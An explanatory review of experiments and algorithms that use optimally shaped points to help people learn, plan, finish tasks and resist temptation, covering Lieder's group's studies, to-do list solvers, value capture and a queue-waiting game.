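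One way to leave a lasting benefit is to reward people for learning something that stays useful after the rewards stop. *How should we incentivize learning?* (Xu, Wirzberger and Lieder, 2019) tested this with 450 people in a spaceship game. Players could reach their destination in ten moves, one square at a time, or search for a secret letter key that would take them there at once. Each move or attempt cost one point. The key stayed the same in later rounds, so finding it could save nine points each time. But most attempts failed, so trying to learn the key usually lost a point in the short term.

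Half the players received "brain points" for their choices, equal to the immediate reward plus the expected change in the long-term value of their skills. A failed attempt could score well because it ruled out one of the letters. Among players who had not tried a letter on their first move, 46 per cent of those with brain points later tried one, compared with 32 per cent of those without. The share who found the key was 24 per cent with brain points and 15 per cent without, a difference just short of statistical significance.

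The average score also doubled, from 24 to 48, but this result is less certain than it sounds. Xu and colleagues used a one-sided test, which counts only evidence of an improvement, and a two-sided test would not have reached the usual threshold. The brain points also came with pleasant and unpleasant sounds, and no comparison group received simpler points. Xu and colleagues left it to future work to test whether people who had received brain points would be keener to learn other skills elsewhere.

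Lieder also rewarded good planning itself. In another online game, people chose a three-step route without knowing how much money each step would bring. They could click on a step to reveal its amount for $1. The first step could gain or lose at most $4 and the last up to $48, so it made sense to look at the possible last steps first.

A program calculated the value of every click a person could make and scored each click they made by how far its value fell below that of the best one. This score is again the optimal advantage, applied to gathering information instead of moving. Poor clicks led to a delay and a message explaining what would have been better. After ten practice rounds, people took a test of 20 rounds. Those who had practised with feedback averaged $36.20 a round, against $24.60 for those who had practised without it. The feedback group began by checking a possible ending in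 98.6 per cent of test rounds, compared with 78.6 per cent for the other group.

Lieder also found that the benefit carried over to harder problems with five steps and lasted at least 24 hours. This is better evidence of learning than the flight game offers, but the harder problems also had the largest amounts at the end, so people could do well by repeating the habit of checking the endings first. It remains unclear whether they would plan better in a problem that called for a different strategy.

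The training combined a penalty with an explanation, so the benefit may not have come from the shaped feedback alone. Later work by Lieder's group suggests that explanations can help on their own. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Rationality Enhancement* page, the group extended a method for having a computer discover good planning strategies and describe them for people to follow, and found in 2022 that these descriptions led to more far-sighted decisions.

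## Five essays in ten days: points that follow long-term value

Lieder's group ran two further experiments, published in 2019, to test whether points can also get people through unpleasant work. Participants had real writing to do, and the points appeared on an online to-do list.

The first list had five daunting writing tasks. People earned a $20 bonus if they finished all five within ten days, but only $3 for each hour's worth of completed work if they finished fewer. They could write the essays in any order, at any time, or not at all. As with the three-day report, almost all of the benefit came at the end, after the effort.

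The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Workers got 15 cents for declining the study and 5 cents for signing up, but 111 of 120 signed up. The website assigned them in turn to four versions of the list. One had no points, one gave every task the same number of points, one gave points computed by optimal gamification, and one showed those optimal values as virtual dollars.

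### Why harder essays earned more

The optimal points came from the same formula as in the flight game, with the set of finished essays as the state. If we ignore discounting and the risk of missing the deadline, an unfinished list is worth the $20 bonus minus the remaining effort. Writing an essay that takes $2 worth of effort reduces the remaining effort by $2, so the long-term value rises by 2 and the essay earns 2 points. An essay that takes $3 worth of effort earns 3 points. The points exactly offset the effort, as they did with the report.

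Suppose instead that each essay earns 2.5 points. To a myopic person who values a point at a dollar, each easier essay then seems to bring a gain of 0.5 and each harder one a loss of 0.5. That person would write the easier essays and stop at the harder ones.

Here is how many people finished all five essays:

| Version of the list | People | Finished all five |
|---|---|---|
| No points | 29 | 17 (58.6%) |
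| Equal points | 28 | 15 (53.6%) |
| Optimal points | 28 | 22 (78.6%) |
| Optimal values shown as dollars | 26 | 24 (92.3%) |

The two groups with optimal values had a combined completion rate of 85.2 per cent, against 56.1 per cent for the other two. They also wrote more words per person, 765 against 458. Mike Oaksford, a psychologist who was not involved in the research, called the difference in completion "quite impressive" in Scientific American's *“Cognitive Prosthesis” Enhances Productivity* (2019).

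The combined difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence for points alone is weaker. Of the 28 people whose list had optimal points, 22 finished, compared with 15 of the 28 whose list had equal points. Fisher's exact test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The dollar version did best, though not significantly better than optimal points, and some people may have mistaken the virtual dollars for real pay.

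Equal points had no detectable effect, but with fewer than 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed one. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about 30 percentage points to a rise of about 20.

### Getting the first essay written

Nearly all of the improvement came from getting people started. Of the people given optimal values, 87.0 per cent finished a first essay, compared with 59.7 per cent of the others. Of everyone who finished one essay, 95.1 per cent went on to finish all five, and optimal values made no significant difference to that share.

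The myopic report writer also failed at the start, but a fully myopic person would fail again at the second essay, which takes effort immediately while the bonus is still far away. Most people who wrote one essay without optimal values carried on. Perhaps they found the writing less unpleasant than they had expected, or perhaps those who started would have finished anyway. Present bias could also explain this, because each finished essay leaves less work to do for the same $20, so the first is the hardest to justify.

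It is also unclear how many of the people who wrote nothing were procrastinating. Some may have decided that $20 was too little for five essays, and giving up ten cents to sign up is weak evidence that they firmly intended to write them. It would help to ask people at the outset when they planned to start and compare their plans with what they did.

### A good project beside a poor one

Since harder tasks earned more points in the first experiment, a simple rule that gives more points to longer tasks might have worked just as well. The second experiment tested such a rule over one week in February 2019. The list now held ten writing tasks, split into two projects of five. Other workers estimated that one project would take 85 minutes and the other 88. Finishing the first paid $20 and the second $1, so the second was a much worse use of time.

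One group saw no points. Another saw 20 points shared out by the length of each task, which gave the poor project about 10.2, slightly more than the good one. A third group saw optimal points, which accounted for each project's payment and what people could earn from other work in the same time. These were positive for the tasks in the good project and negative for those in the poor one.

| Result | No points | Points by length | Optimal points |
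|---|---|---|---|
| Worked on the $1 project | 32.6% | 41.9% | 11.1% |
| Average number of its tasks done | 1.00 | 1.47 | 0.38 |
| Finished the $1 project | 14.0% | 20.9% | 10.0% |
| Finished the $20 project | 34.9% | 37.2% | 42.2% |

Optimal points clearly reduced work on the poor project. Compared with no points, they saved the average person about 0.6 of a task, or about 11 minutes. Points by length seem to have done worse than no points, but the percentages imply groups of about 43 people, so the difference is only four people and could easily be chance.

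The last two rows show no significant differences. The share who finished the good project was about 7 percentage points higher with optimal points than with none, but the true effect could plausibly range from a fall of 13 percentage points to a rise of 28. Lieder's group suggests that ten tasks put so many people off that a benefit became hard to detect. That may be right, but of the two experiments, only the five-essay one showed that optimal points get more worthwhile work done.

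People earned 50 cents for each completed task in a project they left unfinished, so completing four tasks in the poor project paid $2, while completing all five paid $1. They may not have known this, but it makes the number who finished that project hard to interpret.

### Rewards or advice

The theory of shaping treats points as rewards that people add to the other benefits and drawbacks of an action. Points could also work by giving people information. Lieder described them to Scientific American as attainable goals that "signal that they're making progress", which sounds more like information than reward.

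The failure of equal points fits this reading better. If points work as rewards, equal points should at least have persuaded some people to write the easiest essay, unless the points were too small to matter. Yet few people in any group wrote only some of the essays. Optimal points also differed from equal ones in that they represented progress towards the $20. Someone who saw them could tell what an evening's writing was worth, even though no money would arrive that evening.

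In the experiment with two projects, a minus sign beside a task is close to an instruction to skip it. People already knew that the poor project paid $1, but a third of those without points still worked on it. The negative points may simply have drawn attention to the low pay, which people had overlooked. Adding a group that saw the poor project marked "not worth your time", without points, would have tested this.

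Another test would be to multiply all the points by ten, which leaves the advice the same but makes the reward ten times larger. If people then worked more, the points would be acting at least partly as rewards.

Other experiments suggest that feedback can motivate people even if it contains no advice about what to do. Praise such as "You did it! Nice going!" made Garg and Schooler's participants keener to continue, although it contained no information about a task's long-term value. It also made the effort itself feel more rewarding. But it did not significantly raise how actively people reported working, which averaged 8.0 with steps alone and 6.4 in the control group.

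Praise therefore helped at a different stage from the points in the five-essay experiment, which helped people start but made little difference afterwards. This may be because people could see the points before they wrote anything, whereas the praise arrived only after they completed a step.

Rewards can also make work more enjoyable without improving the results. Ozaslan, Sadraddini and Marti (2026), in *Gamification Box*, gave 118 people a dull memory task with meaningless syllables. Those who received enjoyable rewards, such as short video clips, enjoyed the task more than the control group but remembered no more. Ozaslan and colleagues suggest that this enjoyment might help people keep going over a longer period, but the experiment did not test that.

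If people want the points as rewards, a badly designed system may lead them to repeat whatever earns the most, as the bicycle and the boat did. If they instead read the points as advice, a wrong number misleads them about what is worthwhile. Each task in the two essay experiments could be done only once, so neither experiment could show such repetition or test the protection that potential-based shaping offers against endless loops.

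### From paid essays to people's own goals

The researchers in these experiments knew what each goal was worth because they had set the payment, and they had other workers' ratings of how much effort each task would take. Someone who wants to learn Spanish, repair a roof and see more of an old friend has no such figures and would have to invent them before a computer could calculate any points.

Online workers are also used to weighing a task against its pay, which may make them more responsive to numbers than most people. They were doing jobs for a stranger, whereas many of the tasks people put off matter to them for other reasons, such as a thesis that will decide a career or a medical appointment they dread.

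The five-essay experiment had some strengths. The researchers analyzed everyone who created an account, including those who gave up, and measured finished essays instead of asking people how motivated they felt. But they ran it only once, citing the cost and the time, and no independent group appears to have repeated either experiment. Members of Lieder's group have since applied similar feedback elsewhere. For example, Wirzberger, Lado and colleagues (2024) report large gains in focus at the computer in *Optimal feedback improves behavioral focus during self-regulated computer-based work*. Such results make the general approach more credible, but they do not show whether the gain in finished essays would recur.

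### Interest after the points end

Critics have long objected that rewards weaken intrinsic motivation, which is people's own interest in an activity. According to the theory in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 2001), a reward can reduce this interest if it feels controlling, because people come to see the reward as their reason for acting. People can also take a reward as a sign that they are doing well, which increases their interest.

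The same three psychologists had pooled 128 experiments in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999). The main measure was whether people chose to continue an activity after the rewards ended. Rewards for completing a task lowered this persistence by 0.36 standard deviations, and rewards for just working on it lowered it by 0.40. People's reported interest in the task fell less, by 0.17 and 0.15. Positive feedback increased motivation.

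Points on a to-do list resemble the rewards that did harm, because people expect them and must finish a task to get them. But like positive feedback, they are worth no money and they show progress.

The review included only tasks that people found at least moderately interesting. Judy Cameron and David Pierce had concluded in their own 1994 review that teachers had no reason to resist incentive systems. Deci and colleagues objected that the 1994 review mixed boring tasks with interesting ones and included measurements taken while the rewards were still on offer.

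The restriction to interesting tasks matters a good deal for procrastination. Someone who dreads a tax return has little interest in it for points to reduce. The risk of losing interest seems greater for someone who loves playing the piano but struggles to sit down and practise.

Research on gamification in education is more encouraging. *Gamification enhances student intrinsic motivation, perceptions of autonomy and relatedness* (2024) is a meta-analysis whose title states its main finding. *A Meta-Analysis of Gamification's Impact on Student Motivation in K-12 Education* (2025) found that gamification raised pupils' intrinsic motivation by about 0.64 standard deviations, though the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 1.04. Both reviews cover gamification in general, which can include stories and competition as well as points.

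Neither essay experiment followed people after the points stopped. In a later field test by Lieder, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Gamification of Behavior Change*, people who had received points lost their advantage once the points stopped, but they did no worse than the control groups.

In the experiment with two projects, people rated how free they had felt to choose their tasks and how much the website had seemed to manipulate them. The median rating for freedom was 6.2 with optimal points, 5.1 with no points and 4.9 with points by length. The medians for manipulation, in the same order, were 0.50, 1.75 and 1.50. Optimal points did best on both questions, but none of the differences were statistically significant.

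Only 49 people gave these ratings, little more than a third of those in the experiment, and anyone who resented the website had less reason to come back and fill in the survey. The ratings show no sign that people found the points intrusive, but a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected.

### When the score replaces the goal

A score can also change what people care about while they feel entirely free. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a couple on a long European holiday who refused to go to the opera because it would not add enough steps to their Fitbits, and cancelled dinners when they missed their daily targets. Nguyen doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. The step count was clearer than anything else they might have considered.

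The philosopher Nguyen calls this value capture. A person starts with values that are rich, subtle or still forming. An institution or a device offers a simplified version, often a number, and the person lets it dominate their decisions without adapting it to their own life. This concerns Nguyen because people do well when they adjust their values in light of experience, and a ready-made number doesn't change when it fits them badly.

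This can happen even if people choose it. Nguyen acknowledges that many people buy a Fitbit because they want its scores to help them overcome their weakness of will, and that this seems to work. Any harm comes from what the score leaves out, so ratings of freedom and manipulation do not answer the objection.

The essay experiments could not answer it either, because their goals were sums of money from the start, so the points had no richer value to replace. Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) quotes Nguyen on the more worrying case, in which a person's values are "in the process of developing" when the simplified version takes over. A student who is still working out what they want from university might be an example.

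The shaping theorem offers no protection either, because it covers only the rewards in the model. If the couple had entered fitness as their only goal in an app, the theorem would still have held, but the optimal points would have led them to go walking instead of to the opera.

But optimal gamification can leave people more control than a Fitbit does if they set the value of each goal themselves. Nguyen does not count it as value capture when someone uses a simple measure as a tool, regularly checks whether it serves their wider aims, and changes or drops it if it does not. Value capture is harder to notice when a person still says they care about understanding a subject but has come to judge each day's study by its points. An app could make this easier to notice by asking people every few months, with the scores hidden, what they now want from each goal and what is missing from the list.

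## Computing points for a real to-do list

The essay experiments had short lists, and the researchers set the value of every goal. A real to-do list can hold a hundred tasks, and only its owner can say what the goals are worth. Lieder's group wrote two programs that calculate points for such lists. Stojcheski and colleagues built the first in 2020. *Optimal To-Do List Gamification for Long Term Planning* (Consul, Stojcheski and colleagues, 2021) extended it to lists too long to finish.

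### A model of the list

For each goal, the user enters a value, a deadline and a set of tasks. Each task has a time estimate and sometimes its own deadline. The user also enters how many hours they want to work that day, and the program returns a to-do list for the day with points beside each task.

The state is a string of ones and zeros that records which tasks the user has finished. If only the second of three tasks is done, the state is 010. Because tasks take different amounts of time, the model is a semi-Markov decision process, a version of the MDP in which a step can last longer than one unit of time.

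People tend to underestimate how long work will take, a tendency called the planning fallacy. To correct for this, the solver multiplies every time estimate by 1.39, so an estimate of three hours becomes about four hours and ten minutes. Stojcheski and colleagues took the figure from a 1967 study of project planning. The solver also allows the actual time to vary around the corrected estimate.

Each unit of working time reduces the reward by a fixed amount. Finishing all of a goal's tasks adds the value that the user entered, reduced if any were late. To calculate the reduced value, the solver adds up how late the tasks were, multiplies this by a penalty rate, adds 1, and divides the goal's value by the result. With a rate of 0.1 per hour, a goal worth 1,000 whose tasks were five hours late in total gives a reward of 1,000 / 1.5, or about 667.

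The user can also choose to slack off, which brings a small positive reward immediately. In the model, someone who slacks off once does so forever. This is reasonable for an optimal policy, because if slacking off is worth more than any task on the list today, it normally will be tomorrow too. But it leaves out ordinary procrastination, where someone takes an afternoon off and intends to start the next day. For the three-day report, the model would include the values of working (4.3) and never starting (2), but not the value of starting a day late (4.07). The model also assumes that people finish every task they start.

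The goal's reward comes in a separate, automatic step after the last task. Without this step, finishing would bring a large penalty, like the −10 on the last day of the report. With it, the last day of work leads to a state worth the full 12 and earns a shaping reward of 12 − 10 = 2, the same as the other days. The automatic step would score 12 − 12 = 0, so leaving it off the list doesn't change the total.

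### Making the calculation manageable

A list of n tasks has 2ⁿ possible states, so 16 tasks give 65,536 states and 50 tasks give more than 10¹⁵. Backward induction, a standard method, took about 193 seconds to solve a list of 16 tasks.

Stojcheski and colleagues reduce the number of states by solving each goal separately and then deciding what order to pursue them in. If the fifty tasks belong to five goals with ten tasks each, there are 2¹⁰ states within each goal and 2⁵ at the level of goals, or 5,152 in all.

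Most of the possible task orders within a goal make no difference. Suppose a goal has tasks of one, two and three hours and no deadlines. Whatever the order, the user works six hours and then receives the goal's value, so the solver has to evaluate only one order. If tasks have deadlines, the solver puts the task with the nearest deadline first.

The nearest-deadline rule meets every deadline whenever any order can. Stojcheski and colleagues also say it minimises the total penalty, but this is not always true when some deadlines cannot be met. For example, a ten-hour task might be due in five hours and a one-hour task in six. Starting with the nearer deadline makes both tasks five hours late, for a total of ten hours. Doing the short task first makes only the long one late, by six hours.

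The two shortcuts made the solver much faster. It solved ten lists with a total of 800 tasks in about 191 seconds, roughly as long as backward induction took for a single list of 16 tasks. Apps can call the solver as a web service, and the group wanted it to respond within 28 seconds. It met that limit for five goals with 150 tasks each when every task had a single possible duration. With two possible durations per task, it could handle at most about six goals with ten tasks each in that time, so it could account for uncertain durations only on fairly short lists.

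Solving goals separately also means finishing one before starting the next. Stojcheski and colleagues give an example in which this is a mistake:

| Task | Hours needed | Due at hour |
|---|---|---|
| Goal 1, first task | 1 | 1 |
| Goal 1, second task | 3 | 6 |
| Goal 2, first task | 2 | 3 |
| Goal 2, second task | 4 | 10 |

Alternating between the goals meets every deadline exactly. If the user has to finish one goal before starting the other, the best choice is Goal 1, which makes the first task of Goal 2 three hours late. Stojcheski and colleagues expect such errors to stay small because the app recalculates after every task, but recalculating does not help in their own example. After the first hour, continuing with Goal 1 still leads to three hours of lateness, while switching to Goal 2 and finishing it leads to four, so the solver still selects Goal 1.

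### Counting the effort twice

Once the solver has the long-term values, it has to turn them into points. For each task it takes the shaping reward F, multiplies it by 1.1, and adds the task's own expected reward r and a constant b:

points = 1.1F + r + b

For an ordinary task, r is minus the effort. If the points included r, the user would count the effort twice, because Stojcheski and colleagues model the user as someone who adds the points to the reward they already feel.

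If we leave out the 1.1 and the constant for now, the first day of work on the report scores 0 and an afternoon off scores −0.23, as before. A myopic writer who also feels the effort and the pleasure gets −2 for working and −0.03 for the afternoon off, so the writer still puts off the report.

Stojcheski and colleagues argue that adding r is safe because it is equivalent to doubling the original rewards before shaping them. This is correct for a far-sighted user, because neither doubling every reward nor potential-based shaping changes the best policy. But doubling the rewards also doubles the long-term values, so a myopic user would need a shaping reward twice as large. The simplest correction is to show only the shaping reward.

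In the flight game, stars that combined the payoff with the shaping reward worked better than stars for the shaping reward alone. But a writer can't ignore the effort of a day's work in the way those players could follow an instruction to choose by the stars.

Here is how the first day looks to a myopic writer under each method of scoring:

| What the writer counts | Working | Afternoon off |
|---|---|---|
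| Shaping reward and r as points, nothing else | 0 | −0.23 |
| Shaping reward as points, plus felt reward | 0 | −0.23 |
| Shaping reward and r as points, plus felt reward | −2 | −0.03 |
| The same, with the shaping reward multiplied by 1.1 | −1.8 | −0.07 |
| The same, with the constant added to work only | 2 | 0.2 |

(The printed formula for F omits the discount factor. With that version, the third row would be −1.3 and 0.4, so the writer would still take the afternoon off.)

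The multiplier of 1.1 breaks ties. When the shaping reward exactly offsets the effort, all equally good tasks score zero. The extra tenth gives 0.2 to a task with an effort of 2 and 0.4 to one with an effort of 4, so the longer task comes first. Overcoming the double counting on the first day would take a multiplier of about 1.8. The 1.1 also creates a slight bias toward long tasks. A task that takes 11 more units of effort than another can be almost 1 unit worse and still score higher.

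The constant has a much larger effect. Stojcheski and colleagues choose it so that the points for all tasks on the list sum to the total value of the goals. An afternoon off is not on the list, so it earns no points. If it earned the constant too, the constant would cancel out. On a list that contains only the report, the three days of work share 12 points, so each gets 4. A writer who also feels the effort gets 4 − 2 = 2 for working, against 0.2 for the afternoon off, and starts the report because of the constant rather than the shaping reward.

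The constant also adds points to work that is not worth doing. Suppose a project is worth 1 and takes three days, each with an effort of 2. Its points must sum to 1, so each day shows a third of a point, when a correct score would be negative. A user who takes the points as advice may start the project, although the effort will put others off. The program asks users to revise a list if a goal's value per hour is outside a set range, which may catch the worst cases.

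Stojcheski and colleagues illustrate their method with a student who has three goals worth a total of 6,500. The program puts four tasks on the first day's list:

| Task | Time | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Solve exercises | 4 h 11 min | 686 |
| Write up the solutions | 1 h 24 min | 684 |
| Read a philosophy paper | 2 h 47 min | 683 |
| Read the exam regulations | 1 h 24 min | 619 |

The points are nearly equal, although the longest task takes three times as long as the shortest. A student who minds the effort will probably do a short task first. The list also offers 684 points for writing up solutions to exercises the student has not yet solved, because the first solver could not represent tasks that depend on each other.

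### More goals than time

The first solver also assumed there was time for everything, and its points were wrong when there wasn't. Consul and colleagues let users divide goals into several levels of sub-goals and mark each one as essential or optional. A goal counts as complete once its essential parts are done, and the share of its value the user then receives depends on how much of the optional parts is also done. For example, if a goal worth 100 has an essential part with an importance of 60 and an optional part with an importance of 40, finishing only the essential part earns 60. Tasks can also have an intrinsic reward, which the user receives even if the goal is never completed. Users can fix the order of tasks by nesting each one inside the next.

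The program starts at the top, treating each goal as if it were a single task. It then passes each goal's value down to its sub-goals and solves those the same way, until it reaches the individual tasks.

Under the formula for dividing a goal's value, each sub-goal's share grows exponentially with its calculated benefit. A sub-goal whose benefit is 1 higher than another's receives about 2.7 times as much of the value, and one whose benefit is 10 higher receives about 22,000 times as much. The division therefore depends on the units. Multiplying every value and cost on the list by ten doesn't change what is worth doing, but it can move almost all of the points to one sub-goal.

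Consul and colleagues demonstrate the program on a list with one impossible goal:

| Goal | Value | Time needed | Time until deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 12 | 12 |
| B | 500 | 23 | 50 |
| C | 5,000 | 505 | 50 |

The simulated user always does the task with the most points and finishes it in exactly the estimated time. This user completes A, then B, and then stops, because slacking off is worth 10.11 points and the best remaining task in C is worth only 7. Stopping is the right decision, even though C has by far the highest value.

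The ranking below the top task is less reliable. After the user has done two tasks for goal A, the next one has 1,613 points, but the tasks in the second half of A have about 259 each, while several in B have 283. If something prevented the user from doing the top task that day, they would follow the points to B and miss the deadline for A, which has no time to spare. The points are also a poor measure of worth, since the simulated user collects about 13,400 for finishing two goals worth 1,770, including intrinsic rewards.

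Consul and colleagues tested the method on 28 lists they had constructed, comparing its points with those from an exact calculation. The simulated user earned the same reward with both sets of points on every list. However, 15 of the lists allowed enough time to finish everything, so any order would have earned the full reward as long as the user kept working. In ten of the 13 harder lists, a user who did the optional half first would have finished the essential half too late.

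The comparison counted the value of finished goals and tasks but not the effort of completing them. It also assumed a user who looks only at points, so it could not reveal the double counting.

The largest list the program solved within the web service's 30-second limit had nine goals and 576 tasks, all of them essential and equally long. Calculation time grows in proportion to the number of goals, but exponentially with the number of levels and the number of sub-goals at each level. Consul, Stojcheski and Lieder offer app developers the program for free in *Leveraging AI for Effective To-Do List Gamification* (2022).

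### What users say their goals are worth

Both solvers rely on the user's figures, and a moderate error can reverse the advice. If the writer values the report at 9 instead of 12, the long-term value of writing it falls from 4.3 to 1.87. That is less than the value of never starting, which is 2, so a solver would recommend taking every afternoon off. The value of leisure is even less certain, because Stojcheski and colleagues chose a small positive number and left measuring how much people value their free time to future work.

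In *A Cautionary Tale About AI-Generated Goal Suggestions*, Lieder, Chen and colleagues (2022) describe an online experiment in which some people supplied the figures themselves. The researchers randomly assigned 259 people to three groups. People in two of the groups entered at least five goals, with milestones and an estimate of the hours required. They began with the most important thing they wanted to achieve in their lives, which counted as 100 per cent, and rated the value of every other goal against it.

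For one of these groups, the first solver calculated points for each milestone, and the app recommended the goal whose milestone earned the most points per hour. The second group received a randomly picked goal, and the third chose a goal without help.

People rated the calculated suggestions as less useful and less interesting than the random ones, and were less inclined to use the app again. Those given calculated suggestions were also less motivated than people who chose for themselves (a median of 6.3 out of 10, against 8) and planned to spend less time on the goal the following week (a median of two hours, against eight).

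The comparison with people's own choices may partly reflect a dislike of being told what to do, but that cannot explain why random suggestions got better ratings, since the app made those too. Lieder and colleagues think the solver mostly picked small goals that people could finish quickly. One likely reason is the rating scale, which ran from 1 to 100 per cent. If tidying the garage is worth a ten-thousandth as much as a career, the user still has to enter at least 1 per cent, which is a hundred times too high.

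People probably also underestimated how many hours some of the smaller goals would take. The solver multiplies every estimate by 1.39, which cannot correct this because the error may be much larger for some tasks than for others. Lieder and colleagues suggest showing users how long similar goals have taken other people.

Ranking by points per hour may have added to the problem. In the student's list, solving exercises earns about 164 points an hour and reading the exam regulations about 440. If the app kept the constant in the solver's formula, every milestone got the same bonus, so the shortest ones gained the most per hour.

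Whether suggestions were calculated or random accounted for only about 2 to 3 per cent of the variation in ratings of usefulness and interest. The experiment measured opinions and intentions, not progress. People may have undervalued some good suggestions, and the results do not show whether points would help someone finish a goal they had already chosen. But the results do cast doubt on whether a solver can choose goals well from a few rough percentages.

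### Working around the points

People can also respond to a point system in ways its designers did not intend. *Counterproductive effects of gamification* (2019) examines this in Habitica, a task manager that rewards users for completing tasks and punishes them for missing deadlines. The researchers interviewed one user in depth and identified seven kinds of unwanted effect. They then followed 45 people who used Habitica for two weeks.

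All 45 people experienced such effects to some degree. One of the more common was being punished during especially productive periods for not ticking off tasks in time. Less commonly, people relabelled a task as a habit with no due date so that Habitica could not punish them for missing it. People who experienced more of these effects also tended to find the rewards less appropriate, and the effects helped predict how their motivation changed over time. But these figures do not measure how much work people lost because of the effects.

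Optimal gamification would avoid some of these effects. Neither solver deducts points just because a task is still unticked at the end of the day, so someone who spends the whole day on one important task is not punished. Relabelling is harder to prevent. Users can delete a missed deadline to restore the goal's full value, or raise the value of a favourite goal to get more points for it. The shaping theorem does not rule this out, because the user is changing the model.

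Observing people using one of the solvers for several weeks would show how often they do this and whether they get more done. In October 2019, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems announced that Lieder's group was developing a to-do list app and would evaluate it in field experiments. The institute's project page, *Computing Optimal Incentive Structures*, lists six publications, but none is a field test of either solver. The only field experiment among them concerns a daily habit, which does not fit the solvers' model because a user in that model can do each task only once.

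## Repeated temptation: a waiting game and a water-drinking habit

Saving and healthy habits require repeated choices, unlike a task on a to-do list, which stays finished once it is done. Someone who leaves money in a savings account this month can still withdraw it next month, and someone who drinks a glass of water with lunch today faces the same choice tomorrow. Incentives for these behaviors have to work against the same temptation many times.

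### A short queue and a long one

*Overcoming Temptation* (Sukumar, Ward and colleagues, 2022) studied repeated temptation with an online game about waiting in line. Players who join the short queue are served at once and earn 100 points. The long queue has between 4 and 14 places, and in most of the experiments players earn 150 points per place, so they earn 1,500 for a queue of ten. They have to keep pressing a key to move up, and can switch to the short queue at any moment. After being served in either queue, players choose again. Ten visits to the short queue take as many steps as one queue of ten but earn only 1,000 points, so the best policy is to join the long queue every time and stay in it.

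A player who discounts later points may see it differently. This is how the two options look at the start, leaving out effort, for three discount factors per step:

| Discount factor | 1,500 points at the front of the long queue | Ten visits to the short queue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1,487 | 996 |
| 0.957 | 1,010 | 827 |
| 0.875 | 451 | 590 |

Discounting alone cannot explain how people played. A player with a fixed discount factor would either take the short queue at once or wait in the long one until reaching the front, but real players often waited and then gave up. Sukumar and colleagues therefore added to their model a penalty for the effort of each step and a quantity that drifts at random, making the quick reward more or less tempting. They describe this quantity as fluctuating willpower, but caution against equating it with willpower in the psychological sense.

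The drift in willpower explains why people gave up less often the longer they had been in the queue. A player whose willpower is high now will probably still have plenty a moment later. Players with little willpower leave early, so those who remain are mostly people who started with a lot. This can look as if people become more committed as they approach a goal. A version of the model in which willpower was independent from one step to the next predicted that giving up would depend only on the number of steps left, which did not match the data.

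To fit the model, they recorded how often 41 online workers left the queue at each position and found the parameter values that best reproduced those rates. The best-fitting discount factor was 0.957, and the best-fitting effort cost was about 52 points a step. The researchers acknowledge that a model with four adjustable parameters can fit many patterns, so they tested it on new players. For a version of the game that needed twice as many key presses, they refitted only the effort cost, which rose to about 100. They then placed small bonuses along the queue, and the model's predictions were still good without any refitting.

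### Bonuses for impatient and patient players

Sukumar and colleagues next chose bonuses to suit the player. They split the 30 people who had played the harder version into a weaker and a stronger half. The weaker half averaged 103 points per action, barely more than the short queue pays, and had a fitted discount factor of 0.875. The stronger half averaged 132 points and had a fitted discount factor of 0.999.

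For each half of the players, a computer tried every arrangement of up to four bonuses of 50 points along the long queue. The points came out of the final payment, so completing the queue paid the same total as before. Moving 50 points from the final payment to the second step of a ten-step queue adds about 29 points to what the queue seems worth to a player with a discount factor of 0.875, but less than half a point for a player with a factor of 0.999. The search put the bonuses early for the weaker players and late for the stronger ones.

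The researchers also had to avoid the mistake in the bicycle example, which was to reward progress that can be undone without penalty. If all four bonuses came on the first step, a player could collect 200 points, switch to the short queue for another 100, and start again. That earns 300 points in two steps, or 150 a step, the same rate as waiting to the front. They therefore ruled out any arrangement in which a player could average more than 100 points a step by leaving partway.

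In a new experiment, 54 people played with early bonuses, with late bonuses and with no bonuses. As predicted, the weaker players did better with early bonuses and the stronger players did better with late ones, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.001). Players also did better with either kind of bonus than with none. The paper shows the size of these gains only in a chart.

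The comparison with no bonuses needs some caution because the researchers classified players as weak or strong by their results without bonuses. Some of the weak players had probably just had a bad run and would have improved in the other episodes anyway. That effect cannot explain why weak players did better with early bonuses than with late ones.

A last experiment tested predictions for individuals. The researchers fitted the model to four minutes of play by each of 39 people, then predicted their results with early and late bonuses. The correlations with the actual results were 0.81 and 0.85, but good players tend to do well under any schedule. Choosing a schedule for someone requires predicting which one suits them better, and the correlation for that prediction was 0.42, which accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation. This is respectable, given that a few minutes of play provide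 a noisy measure. No player received a schedule computed for them alone, so the benefit of fully individual incentives remains a prediction.

Sukumar and colleagues also simulated a savings account that pays 10 per cent interest for ten years, with bonuses paid out of the savings. For people who discount steeply, well-timed bonuses raised expected savings by roughly 10 per cent. For patient people, the best schedule had no bonuses, because money paid out early stops earning interest. Awarding the bonuses by lottery raised the simulated gain further, since people tend to overweight small chances of winning.

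Each step in the game took about two seconds, so at a discount factor of 0.875 a reward one minute away is worth less than 2 per cent of its face value. Nobody could manage their finances with discounting that steep. The discount factor describes how people behaved in this game, and the researchers say it is uncertain whether choices over months or years follow the same pattern.

### Estimating the person's bias or the value of waiting

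Shaping with V* would not require an estimate of the player's impatience. Ignoring effort, suppose the potential is 150 points for each place gained in a queue of ten. Every step forward scores 150, including the last, where the player earns 1,500 points but loses 1,350 of potential. Taking the short queue at the start scores 100. Leaving the long queue after four steps scores 100 − 600 = −500, because the player loses the potential gained in those steps. Staying scores higher at every step, so the same points work for both patient and impatient players.

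These points would be hard to pay out as money, because a player who left after four steps would have to hand back 600. An app can easily subtract points from a score, but a bank cannot easily reclaim a prize it has paid out. Sukumar and colleagues' bonuses are real payments that players keep, and they come out of a fixed total. Only a few bonuses can be placed, so it matters where each player is likely to give up.

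*The Price of Uncertainty in Present-Biased Planning* (2017) uses the graph model, with penalty fees as the incentive, to study how much more reward is needed when the designer doesn't know a person's bias. It defines the price of uncertainty as the reward needed to keep people motivated when one set of fees has to work for a whole range of biases, divided by the reward needed when the designer knows the bias. Small differences in bias can change behaviour a great deal, so fees designed for the wrong bias may have no effect.

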